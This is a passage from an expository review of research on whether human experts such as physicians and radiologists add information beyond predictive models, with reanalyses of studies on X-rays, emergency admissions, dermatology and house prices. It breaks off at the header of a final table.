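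The five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two thirds of the actions were plausibly targeted using private context. This estimate seems too high because it counts every use of a type that passed the test, although passing requires only that some uses be related to the outcome. They also matched students on what the university knew at enrollment, such as school grades. An adviser who just looked at a student's latest university grades could therefore pass the test, even though a model could use those grades too.

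The advisers' written notes are more direct evidence that they used private context. In a case based on one note, an adviser learns that a student's medical condition rules out long walks and plans a timetable with classrooms close together. The notes can show what an adviser knew and did, but not how the student would have done otherwise.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence that experts have nothing to add. Schechtman and colleagues point out that rare actions leave few informative pairs, so the test may miss what experts add in those cases. Experts might also use private context well for one group and badly for another, and the two effects could cancel in the total loss.

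### How much the extra information is worth

With enough data, even a slight dependence between M and Y gives a very small τ, so the test does not measure how useful the expert's information is. The framework of Guo and colleagues does, by applying their definition of the value of a signal to what one decision maker adds to another. Let D be an answer that is already available, such as the model's prediction, and let V be a further signal, such as the expert's answer. Write R for the highest expected payoff that anyone could get from the information in brackets. Then

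value of V beyond D = R(D and V) − R(D)

To estimate this, the analyst trains one predictor of the outcome on D alone and another on D and V. For each case, the analyst finds the best decision according to each predictor and compares the payoffs the two decisions would have earned. The overall value is the average difference over all cases. The instance-level value, as Guo and colleagues call it, is the average difference over only the cases where V took a particular value, such as "admit".

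The 100 invented patients from the first section illustrate both. The physician's answer moves the estimated risk from 30% to 37% for the 70 she admits and to 13% for the 30 she sends home. If the payoff is 1 minus the squared error, her answers raise the expected payoff by 0.012 per patient overall. Each "send home" raises it by (0.30 − 0.133)² = 0.028, and each "admit" by only 0.005, because "admit" moves the estimate less.

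The value of the physician's decisions depends heavily on how the hospital weighs missed adverse outcomes against unnecessary admissions. Suppose it considers one missed adverse outcome as bad as four unnecessary admissions, so it admits patients whose risk is above 20%. Without the physician, it would admit all 100. If it follows her, it avoids 26 unnecessary admissions but misses 4 adverse outcomes, a net gain equivalent to avoiding 10 unnecessary admissions. All of this gain comes from the patients she sends home.

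These instance-level values depend on the physician's answer, so the hospital learns them only after asking her. To decide in advance which patients to ask her about, it would have to average these values over the answers she might give at each x, which again requires many similar cases.

The values are also upper limits on what better use of the information could add. They leave out the penalty that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes for misusing information, so real users often fall short of them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value, but the answers people gave after seeing them contained only about 30%.

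### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether their measure predicts how much an AI helps people. It tested what an AI adds to a person rather than what an expert adds to a model. Each of 421 members of the public in the United States estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Two of the features, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, appeared as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales, so participants could make little sense of them.

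One AI used all six features, with added noise to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that participants could interpret. Their average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the price. But with the best possible use, the first AI's predictions would have improved the participants' own estimates more, reducing the average error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second AI's.

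Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered it, using a standard method called SHAP. A third group saw this along with highlights on the features that gave the AI useful information beyond what people's own estimates contained. The participants' average error fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

| What participants saw | AI with six features | AI with four features |
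|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Prediction and feature effects | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Prediction, feature effects and highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

These reductions can exceed 4.6 and 2.0 points because those figures assume that someone has already made the best use of the participants' first estimates, and the participants had not done so.

Over all three conditions, the six-feature AI reduced errors by 6.24 points and the four-feature AI by 5.96, not a significant difference (p = 0.555 after correction for several tests). The six-feature AI helped more only when highlights showed people where to look. Without them, the four-feature AI helped slightly more, although it had less to add. For the six-feature AI, adding the highlights helped significantly more than showing the feature effects alone (p = 0.002) or the prediction alone (p = 0.010). The tests appear to treat each person's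 12 estimates as independent, which probably makes these results look more certain than they are. The experiment gives some evidence that the highlights help, but little that an AI with more complementary information automatically helps people more.

### Radiologists' reports and the choice of predictor

In a reanalysis of chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues trained five image models to predict heart problems, as defined by blood tests, and compared their predictions with radiologists' written reports. A program reduced each report to positive, negative or uncertain. On 12,229 new images, the reports contained information about heart problems that each model's predictions lacked, and vice versa. This comparison cannot show whether the reports reflected something about the patient that was not in the image or whether the radiologists read the image better than these models did.

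The estimated value of the information also depends on the analyst's choice of predictor. On the X-ray data, three standard methods gave estimates of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the same information, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues prove that poor calibration can lower the estimate by at most twice the predictor's calibration error on this scale. For the neural network, which gave the lowest estimate, that limit is 0.072, almost as large as the estimate.

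## Finding groups of inputs the model cannot tell apart but the expert can

ExpertTest relies on patients with nearly identical features, who are too few to show which groups benefit from a physician's judgment. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues form larger groups by putting patients together if no model the hospital could realistically use can predict which of them will have the outcome. If the physician's answers still correlate with the outcome within such a group, she adds something those models miss.

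### Indistinguishable subsets

The method starts with a class of models, F. It might contain eight particular algorithms, or all decision trees up to a certain size. Each model f in F turns the features into a number between 0 and 1. A group of inputs S is an indistinguishable subset if, for every f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within S

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if they tend to be high together and zero if a straight-line fit on either one does not help predict the other. The tolerance α has to be small because the covariance of two quantities between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25.

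A multicalibrated partition divides all inputs into such subsets, with no overlap. The subsets can differ greatly in risk, with perhaps 5% of patients doing badly in one and 90% in another. But within a subset, no model in F predicts outcomes much better than the subset's average does.

Whether a subset is indistinguishable depends on the model class F. Suppose an outcome happens when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present, and the four combinations are equally common. Half of the cases are positive whether or not the first feature is present, and the same is true of the second. Every weighted sum of the two features therefore has zero covariance with the outcome, so if F contains only these sums, all the cases form one indistinguishable subset. A physician who knows the rule would classify every case correctly without any private context, and so would a decision tree that splits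 on both features.

### How boosting finds the subsets

If F contains only a few fixed models, an analyst can group inputs so that each model's predictions are nearly constant within a group. A model that is constant within a group has zero covariance with the outcome there. More generally, Alur and colleagues show that a group is indistinguishable with tolerance α if no model's predictions vary by more than 4α within it.

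For an infinite class they use boosting, which builds an accurate predictor out of many weak ones. The algorithm comes from Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*. A calibrated predictor h is multicalibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns any value v, no model in F is related to the remaining errors Y − v. For classes that allow rescaling and shifting of their models, Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that a calibrated predictor is multicalibrated exactly when no model in F has a lower squared error than h on any group of cases with the same prediction. Their algorithm looks for such models and uses them:

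1. Start with any predictor and round its predictions to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. For each value on the grid, take the cases with that prediction and fit the best model in F to their outcomes.
3. Replace the old predictions with the fitted ones and round again.
4. Repeat until a round lowers the overall squared error by less than a chosen amount, then keep the predictor from before that round.

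The cases that share a final prediction form one subset. The procedure must stop because the squared error starts at 1 or less and each completed round reduces it by at least the chosen amount. If that amount is 0.005, there can be at most 200 rounds. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes a version that also works with other losses, such as the logistic loss.

Boosting doesn't always extract everything the features contain. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that multicalibration guarantees the best possible predictor from X if and only if F meets a weak learning condition. The condition requires that on any set of inputs where the best predictor beats a constant, some model in F also beats the constant, if only slightly. Weighted sums fail this condition in the example with two features. If the algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, it stops immediately, even though the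 features completely determine the outcome. Making F larger doesn't necessarily help, since even a very large collection of random groups would leave a constant prediction approximately multicalibrated.

### What the expert's answer adds within a subset

The next step is to fit a separate line in each subset that predicts the outcome from the expert's answer:

predicted outcome = γ + βM

For a new patient, the features determine which line to use, and the physician's answer determines the point on it. In a subset where her answers have no covariance with the outcome, the slope β is zero and the prediction does not depend on them. The method combines her answer with the features rather than serving as a deferral rule, but it also identifies subsets where asking her would not help.

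Alur and colleagues prove that, within each subset, the line improves on every model f in F by at least a known amount:

squared error of f − squared error of the line ≥ 4 Cov(Y, M)² − 2α

The proof has two steps. The first shows that a constant is nearly as good as f. Let c be the average of f(X) in the subset. Multiplying out the squares gives

E[(Y − c)²] − E[(Y − f(X))²] = 2 Cov(f(X), Y) − Var(f(X))

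The covariance is at most α and the variance is never negative, so the constant c is worse than f by at most 2α. The average of Y is the best constant, so it is also worse than f by at most 2α.

The second step compares the line with this best constant. By a standard regression result, the line lowers the squared error by Cov(Y, M)² / Var(M). Because M lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(Y, M)². The constant's squared error may exceed that of f by as much as 2α, so subtracting 2α from the reduction gives the result.

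The 100 invented patients with identical features form a subset with α = 0. The physician admitted 70 of them, and 30 of the 100 did badly, including 26 of those admitted. The covariance is 0.26 − 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.05, so the theorem guarantees a reduction in squared error of at least 0.010. The actual reduction is 0.012, although the predicted labels still don't change.

The guarantee is positive only if the covariance exceeds √(α/2) in size. For models that output only "yes" or "no", Alur and colleagues show that a covariance above this threshold also means no single model in F explains the physician's signal in the subset. If one did, her answer would add nothing once we knew the model's.

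Confirming that α is small enough is very hard in practice. For a covariance of 0.05, α must be below 0.005. The result that links boosting to α guarantees this only if no model in F can lower the squared error in any subset by more than about 0.000006, and no hospital has enough patients to check that. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot necessarily verify the condition. They treat the theory as a guide for choosing subsets in which an analyst can test the expert directly.

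The method also works when the expert gives more than an "admit" or "discharge" decision. For example, a language model or other network could turn a physician's free-text notes into a prediction. If that prediction is roughly calibrated within the subset, nearly the same guarantee holds. A note about blood thinners could then improve the prediction even if the physician ignored it in her decision.

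### The chest X-ray study

Alur and colleagues applied the method to eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public chest X-ray competition. The algorithms had been trained on 224,316 images of 65,240 patients, and the test used 500 other images. Eight radiologists had labelled each test image. The majority vote of five of them served as the true label, and the other three were the experts being tested. The main task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Across all 500 images, the three radiologists and the eight algorithms performed about equally well.

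Because F had only eight members, no boosting was necessary. A clustering program sorted the images by their eight labels and produced two groups. In the first, which has 148 images (29.6%), every algorithm labeled every image "positive", so α is zero. The second group holds the other 352 images, including all those on which the algorithms disagree. If an algorithm gives both labels within a group, its predictions vary by 1, and the 4α rule gives a tolerance of 0.25. Any two quantities between 0 and 1 satisfy that tolerance, so the theory guarantees nothing about the second group.

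The study measures accuracy by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. All eight algorithms score 0 on the 148 images, because each gives the same answer for every image and a constant answer cannot correlate with anything. All three radiologists score higher. Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperform every algorithm on nearly 30% of patients, whom a hospital could identify in advance by running the algorithms.

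### Correlation and correct answers

The paper reports true positive rates (sensitivity) and true negative rates (specificity), but not how many answers were correct. The rates are precise enough to recover the counts. Only 106 positives and 42 negatives fit all six published rates and the total of 148. The last four columns of this table are a recalculation from the rates, not figures from the paper:

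| Who answers | True positive rate | True negative rate | Positives right (of 106) | Negatives right (of 42) | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "positive" | 100% | 0% | 106 | 0 | 71.6% | 0 |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 89 | 18 | 72.3% | 0.28 |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 77 | 20 | 65.5% | 0.19 |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 99 | 8 | 72.3% | 0.19 |

Two of the three radiologists each gave 107 correct answers, one more than the algorithms. The third gave nine fewer than the algorithms. These numbers do not support the claim that the radiologists are more accurate on this subset, if "more accurate" means more often right.

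The two measures disagree because they reward different things. If p is the share of positives in the subset, then

Cov(Y, M) = p(1 − p) × (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

The covariance and correlation are positive whenever the two rates add up to more than 100%. Being right more often than someone who always answers "positive" is harder, because a radiologist must recognise more negatives than the number of positives she misses. With 106 positives and 42 negatives, she must recognise about 2.5% of the negatives to make up for missing 1% of the positives. Radiologist 2's answers are informative, but she recognised 20 negatives and missed 29 positives, so she was right less often than someone who always answers "positive".

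A radiologist who answers "negative" overrides the eight algorithms. Radiologist 1 was right in 18 of 35 overrides, radiologist 2 in 20 of 49, and radiologist 3 in 8 of 15. As in the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, overriding helps only if it is right more than half the time, and 18 out of 35 is hard to distinguish from a coin toss. The one-half threshold is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a missed collapse counted 1.2 times as much as a false alarm, always answering "positive" would beat all three radiologists.

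The radiologists' answers could still improve a probability estimate, which is what the theorem is about. Of the images that radiologist 1 called positive, 79% were positive, compared with 49% of those she called negative. Using these two figures instead of the overall 72% lowers the squared error on the 148 images from 0.203 to 0.187. This reduction of 0.016 is above the theorem's lower limit of 0.012. The reduction is about 0.007 for each of the other two radiologists. A hospital could use such estimates to decide which of the 148 patients to re-examine first.

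The radiologists saw only the X-ray, which the algorithms also had, so this advantage came from reading the same image differently rather than from private context in the sense of U. Alur and colleagues therefore suggest that the results are a lower limit on what radiologists could add. This holds for the information available, since seeing the patient can only increase it, but not necessarily for the radiologists' accuracy, because people sometimes give such information too much weight.

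The evidence is weaker still because the true labels came from the majority vote of five other radiologists, so a radiologist scores well by agreeing with colleagues. If radiologists share a habit that the algorithms haven't learned, such as ignoring a certain faint shadow, that habit would look like skill whether or not the lung had collapsed. A later scan or another independent test would be a better standard.

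Thresholds may also explain part of the difference. Image classifiers usually produce a score, which a cut-off turns into a label, and the clustering used only the labels. Two images that all eight algorithms labeled positive may have had very different scores. With a stricter cut-off, the algorithms might have labeled some of the 148 positives negative, much as the radiologists did. Analyzing the full scores could show whether the algorithms truly could not tell these images apart.

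The results were similar for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For each condition, at least two radiologists had higher correlations than the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients. The pattern looked the same for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs, but there were too few cases to be confident.

### Guessing from a photo who escaped

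In a second data set, people have information that the model lacks, though they are not experts. For *Algorithmic and human prediction of success in human collaboration from visual features*, Saveski, Awad and colleagues (2021) collected 43,113 photos of groups that had just played an escape game, in which players have an hour to solve puzzles and get out of a locked room. The groups held up signs such as "winners!" or "losers" in the photos, and software read the outcome from the signs. About 42% of the groups had escaped. The researchers then blurred the signs but left the faces clear, and asked crowd workers to guess which groups had escaped.

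The algorithms received only features that other software had extracted from the photos, such as the number of people, their estimated ages, how much they smiled and how close together they stood. The crowd workers could also see posture and anything else that the blurring left visible. In the main comparison, four groups of 100 workers saw 0, 4, 8 or 12 photos with the answers before they began. Their accuracy was 58.2%, 64.5%, 64.0% and 67.4% respectively, while the best algorithm reached 71.6%. The group without examples did no better than someone who always guessed that the players had failed.

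Saveski and colleagues also counted how often only one source was right. For the best algorithm and the best-trained workers, this happened on 37% of the photos. The algorithm alone was right on 20.8% and the worker alone on 16.2%, so when the two disagreed, the worker was right about 44% of the time. When they agreed, both were wrong only about 19% of the time. Disagreement is a useful warning that the algorithm may be wrong, but on average it did not justify switching to the worker's answer.

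Alur and colleagues reanalysed these guesses to see whether they would still add information beyond a larger class of models. They considered all regression trees of depth up to five and used boosting to build a predictor from 33 features. On 860 test photos, the predictor was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of workers. But the guesses of all four groups, including the one without examples, correlated with the outcome inside every subset that boosting produced. Alur and colleagues conclude that people provide information that no tree in the class can extract from the features.

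The predictor's results give reason to doubt this. It rated 259 photos at exactly 0, another 309 at no more than 0.1, and the remaining 292 at 0.9 or above. If those ratings were calibrated on new photos, at least 90% of its answers would be right, but only 72.2% were. The predictor had evidently fitted chance patterns in its training data. Even a small tree may therefore still be able to find a relationship between the features and the outcome within the predictor's subsets.

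The workers' guesses could reflect the same relationship. In the original study, how much a group smiled had by far the strongest correlation with people's guesses, and smiling is one of the features. Some of what the workers appear to add may therefore be information that a better-fitted model would have used. A more convincing test would fit small trees to new photos within each subset and show that the trees cannot predict the outcome but the workers' guesses still can.

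### Emergency patients in seven groups

Unlike the radiologists, the emergency physicians had private context. Alur and colleagues formed the seven patient groups from the previous section by boosting trees with up to three successive splits. The trees could use the Glasgow-Blatchford score and its nine inputs, so no group could mask a difference that the score would show. Among the 724 test patients, the physicians' decisions still correlated with outcomes within groups, and one group stood out.

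Seven groups are few enough to base a policy on. In each, the hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the physician decide, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Alur and colleagues computed how each would have done on the 724 test patients and described two in detail:

| Policy | Decisions automated | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician decides everywhere | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
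| Admit everyone in the highest-risk group, physician decides elsewhere | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Physician decides in one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The second policy changes no decisions, because the physicians had already admitted every patient in the highest-risk group. It would save them some time and protect against an occasional lapse. The physicians' decisions in that group contain no information, since they never vary.

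The third policy leaves the physician only the group in which her judgment adds most. If 42% of the test patients had an adverse outcome, as in the full data, the policy would avoid about 98 unnecessary admissions and miss about 7 more adverse outcomes, or about 14 admissions avoided for each additional patient wrongly sent home. Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use because it falls short of the 99% sensitivity in the guidelines. The figures are probably also somewhat optimistic, since with 2,187 policies and only 724 patients, some policies will look good by chance.

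In many hospitals, each physician decides when to follow the algorithm. One might ignore it for patients with high blood pressure and another for patients over 65. Alur and colleagues show that a single predictor can serve all these physicians if the partition is also multicalibrated for their habits. For each physician, the predictor is then nearly as good as any model in F on the patients for whom that physician follows it. Within a subset of the partition, its squared error on those patients can be higher than the model's by up to 6α divided by their share of the subset. At α = 0.001, this is 0.06 for a physician who follows the algorithm for one patient in ten. The result covers only habits that depend on the features, so it excludes a physician who overrides the algorithm after a patient mentions blood thinners, because her choice then depends on U.

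### How the choice of models changes the finding

The emergency data show how much the conclusion depends on F. Alur and colleagues grouped the same patients in three ways:

| Patients in a group share | Number of groups | What it means if physicians' decisions predict outcomes within groups |
|---|---|---|
| All nine inputs | 669 | Physicians use something outside the nine inputs |
| The same total score | Up to 24 | Physicians add to this score, but another model might too |
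| The same prediction from boosted small trees | 7 | Physicians add something that no small tree finds |

The first grouping supports the strongest conclusion, but most of its groups contain only a few patients. The second has larger groups, and the physicians' decisions were informative at most scores, including those just above and below the recommended threshold for admission. But patients with the same score can have very different inputs, and a model that used the inputs directly might separate them as well as the physicians did. The third is a compromise between the two. With more data, the hospital could repeat it with deeper trees, which would bring it closer to the first.

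If F contained every function of X, each indistinguishable subset with α = 0 would consist of inputs with the same p(x). Any covariance within a subset between the expert's answer and the outcome would then come from information outside the features, provided the answer didn't affect the outcome. With a smaller class, the expert may instead be using a rule that the class leaves out, as in the example with two features. A middle option is to let F contain every function of X that a computer can calculate efficiently. If we assume that the expert's mind has similar limits, an answer that no model in F can reproduce again suggests outside information.

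A hospital deciding whether to automate with its current models doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because the physician's answers improve the predictions either way. But the explanation matters for what the hospital does next. A better model could eventually match the physician's advantage if it comes from the features, but if it comes from what she learns at the bedside, it will last until the hospital records that information.

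## Controlled experiments that vary what the expert knows

When a physician's recorded decisions are informative, it is often unclear whether she learned something from the patient or just used the features better than the models did. An experiment can separate these explanations by showing experts similar cases and randomly choosing which ones include a particular piece of context. Any systematic difference in accuracy between the two groups of cases is then an effect of the context.

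*Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1993 paper, proposed that whether people or statistical models predict better depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it. Experiments can test this only with context that can be shown on a screen, which could in principle also become a feature. They leave out what a physician notices in a patient's manner.

Some of these experiments use classification tasks, in which radiologists and dermatologists name a condition or fact-checkers judge whether a statement is true. In others, people estimate a number, such as the price of a house or the demand for a product. A small correction in the right direction makes a price estimate more accurate, but it may leave a diagnosis unchanged. Numerical tasks are therefore good for studying how people use context, but they don't show how often context would change a label.

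### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 former Stanford patients. Depending on the case, they saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both.

The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can help when the image is ambiguous. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the likely explanation is pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

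The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on the same X-rays as the algorithms in Alur and colleagues' study. It gives a probability for each condition based only on the image, as the researchers told the radiologists. For each condition, the radiologists gave their own probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

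Agarwal and colleagues arranged the cases in three ways:

| Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each of the four conditions, none seen twice |
| 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI's predictions, then with them |

Nobody in the first group could remember a patient from an earlier reading. In the other two groups, the researchers could see how the same radiologist's assessment of the same patient changed, which they needed to study how people use the AI. The three groups made 41,920 assessments in total. Some participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference.

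Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists at another hospital provided the standard. Each estimated the probability of each condition, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the average estimate exceeded 50%.

### What the history and the AI each added

The clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the standard by 4.0%. This improvement was statistically significant but small, about 0.009 compared with an average gap of 0.22 over the whole experiment. The AI's predictions did not significantly change the average gap, and the history helped about as much with the AI as without it.

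The effect of the history is harder to interpret because the five specialists who set the standard had also read it. Reading the history may have moved the participants' answers closer to the specialists' even where it pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The standard also puts the AI, which had no history, at a disadvantage. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other versions of the standard, including one limited to cases where the specialists' average was clearly above or below 50%, but all these versions rely on radiologists' opinions. The 4.0% is also an average over all the patients, so a hospital could not use it to decide which patients' histories are worth reading.

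The AI's predictions were better than those of 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases by risk, was 0.85. Even so, the best formula for combining its prediction with the assessment of a radiologist who had read the history reached 0.88, so each source added information the other lacked.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. The predictions helped where the AI gave a probability below 20%, but made the radiologists do worse where the AI was unsure. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better after seeing the prediction, while those who had been confident that a condition was absent did worse. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

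About 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite reanalyses of their data in which neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy tended to gain more.

### Two mistakes in using the AI's prediction

A radiologist who used the prediction correctly could not do worse with it on average. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' revised probabilities with the best possible revision. They worked with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and fitted the equation

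log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the AI's prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Someone who revises correctly has b = d = 1 and measures the strength of the evidence after allowing for what she already knows.

In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition has a 50% probability, and the AI then provides new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Her probability should rise to 91%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to about 65%.

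Underweighting alone would not explain why the AI's predictions sometimes did harm. A radiologist who adjusts her estimate in the right direction but too little still benefits, because whenever the prediction changes her decision, a perfect reasoner would have made the same change.

The radiologists' second mistake, which causes the harm, was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. This mistake includes the double counting that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models, but it can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition (the figures are invented). A radiologist puts the probability at 70% from an X-ray, and the AI gives 30%. Taken alone, the AI's 30% is evidence for the condition because it is twice the usual rate, so if she treats it as independent, she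 should raise her estimate to 85%. But an X-ray that looks so suspicious to her would normally get a high score from the AI too, so a score of 30% may be a reason to lower her estimate.

The data show this pattern. Where the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average gave higher probabilities after seeing it, although correct use of the prediction would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the assessments by how a radiologist who ignored the overlap would revise, compared with one who allowed for it:

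| Revision when ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Effect of the AI on the gap from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than it should go | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by how common they are, the three effects add up to +0.002, which is consistent with the average effect of about zero.

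The case for this explanation is fairly strong. Two versions of the equation that allowed for the overlap fitted significantly worse, although they also gave the AI less weight than the radiologist's own view. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This counts against another explanation Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists just report the higher of the two probabilities, for instance because they fear being sued for a missed finding. However, the researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and it assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported without the AI capture everything her reading shared with the AI's prediction.

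### Why most cases go to the radiologist or the AI alone

Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the best way to divide the work. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the prediction. The result is a kind of deferral rule. It uses only the AI's prediction, which is based on the X-ray, so a hospital could apply it before anyone reads the patient's history.

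The best rule depends on how costly mistakes are. The researchers valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed finding. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. The rule with the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient compared with having a radiologist read every case alone.

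In the experiment, when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, seeing its prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone still did better. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, but seeing its prediction made them worse. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with AI assistance. The AI's uncertainty alone is not a reason to defer to radiologists, as the earlier example of pure chance showed, but here the researchers had also measured the radiologists' performance on the same cases.

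The recommendation holds only while radiologists keep making these mistakes. If they used the AI correctly, the best rule would show them its prediction whenever they were involved. At a cost of $10,000 per missed finding, only 21% of cases would then go to the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether training or long experience could bring radiologists closer to using the AI correctly. Their rule also handles one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would read just as well if they knew they were getting only the difficult cases. An AI more accurate than CheXpert, which dates from 2019, would probably take over more of the work.

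In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy for fact-checking was also to automate the cases on which the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction helped this time, but it added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. People again reacted too little to the AI, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information and to a lesser extent because they distrusted the AI.

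### Giving the context to the model

Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether giving the history to the AI as well would help. Large training sets seldom include medical notes because someone has to check them by hand for identifying details before developers can use them. A study of skin cancer diagnosis by Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026, shows that adding context to a model can make it worse.

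The researchers used an existing test for doctors with 1,117 standardised cases, each containing a photograph of the lesion, a magnified image taken with a skin microscope, and the patient's history and demographic details. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, 652 physicians completed the test 1,092 times between March 2023 and August 2025. Thomas said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that earlier comparisons had been unfair to doctors because the cases were unlike those in a clinic. This test included rare tumours and harmless conditions that resemble cancer.

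The task was to choose among nine diagnostic categories. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, gives these results, where PanDerm is a recent AI model for skin images:

| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm with clinical photographs and patient data added | 66.3% |
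| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| An older neural network | 56.7% |

PanDerm scored 5.9 percentage points lower with the additional inputs, so its shortfall grew by more than the new information was worth. The researchers think the likely cause is that PanDerm had learned from close-up photographs, while those in the test were taken from further away and showed more of the surroundings. The patient's history may therefore have done no harm. Testing PanDerm with the history but without these photographs would have helped to settle this.

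When the question was only whether a lesion was benign or malignant, the fuller version correctly identified 97% of the benign lesions, compared with 94% for the image-only version. But the image-only version had the higher average of sensitivity and specificity, so the fuller version must have missed more cancers.

Anriot and colleagues say that human readers, unlike the model, benefit from clinical context. Their study is weak evidence for that, because the physicians had the context on every case. The most experienced group's two-point lead over the AI could come from the patient's history, greater skill with the images, or both. To measure how much the history contributed, a study would have to withhold it from some physicians, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

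### House prices with something the model lacks

Experiments on house prices are cheaper because members of the public can take part. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024), participants received estimates from a model that used a table of facts about each house. They also saw a photograph of the house, which the model did not use. The photograph might show a neglected garden or an attractive street that the table leaves out. People and the model together were more accurate than either alone, which Hemmer and colleagues note had rarely been observed before. Developers can now give photographs to a model too, so this advantage may not last.

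The photograph was obviously information that the model lacked. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people may not realise which information the model lacks. In earlier interviews, staff who screened calls to a child protection hotline had said they were unsure what information their risk model used.

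Holstein and colleagues recruited 664 adults in the United States to estimate the prices of 24 houses from the same Iowa data that Guo and colleagues used. Everyone saw eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The model used only five of the facts, leaving out the rating of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. The researchers chose the houses so that including the three missing facts would raise the model's prediction for half and lower it for the rest. Participants therefore couldn't succeed by always guessing higher than the model.

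For the first 12 houses, participants learned the actual price after each estimate. For the last 12, which the main analysis uses, they did not. One group received no information about what the model lacked. A second group received one message about it at the start, and a third also had the missing facts highlighted on every house. On average, the participants' estimates were closer to the actual price than the model's by these amounts:

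| What participants were told | Improvement over the model |
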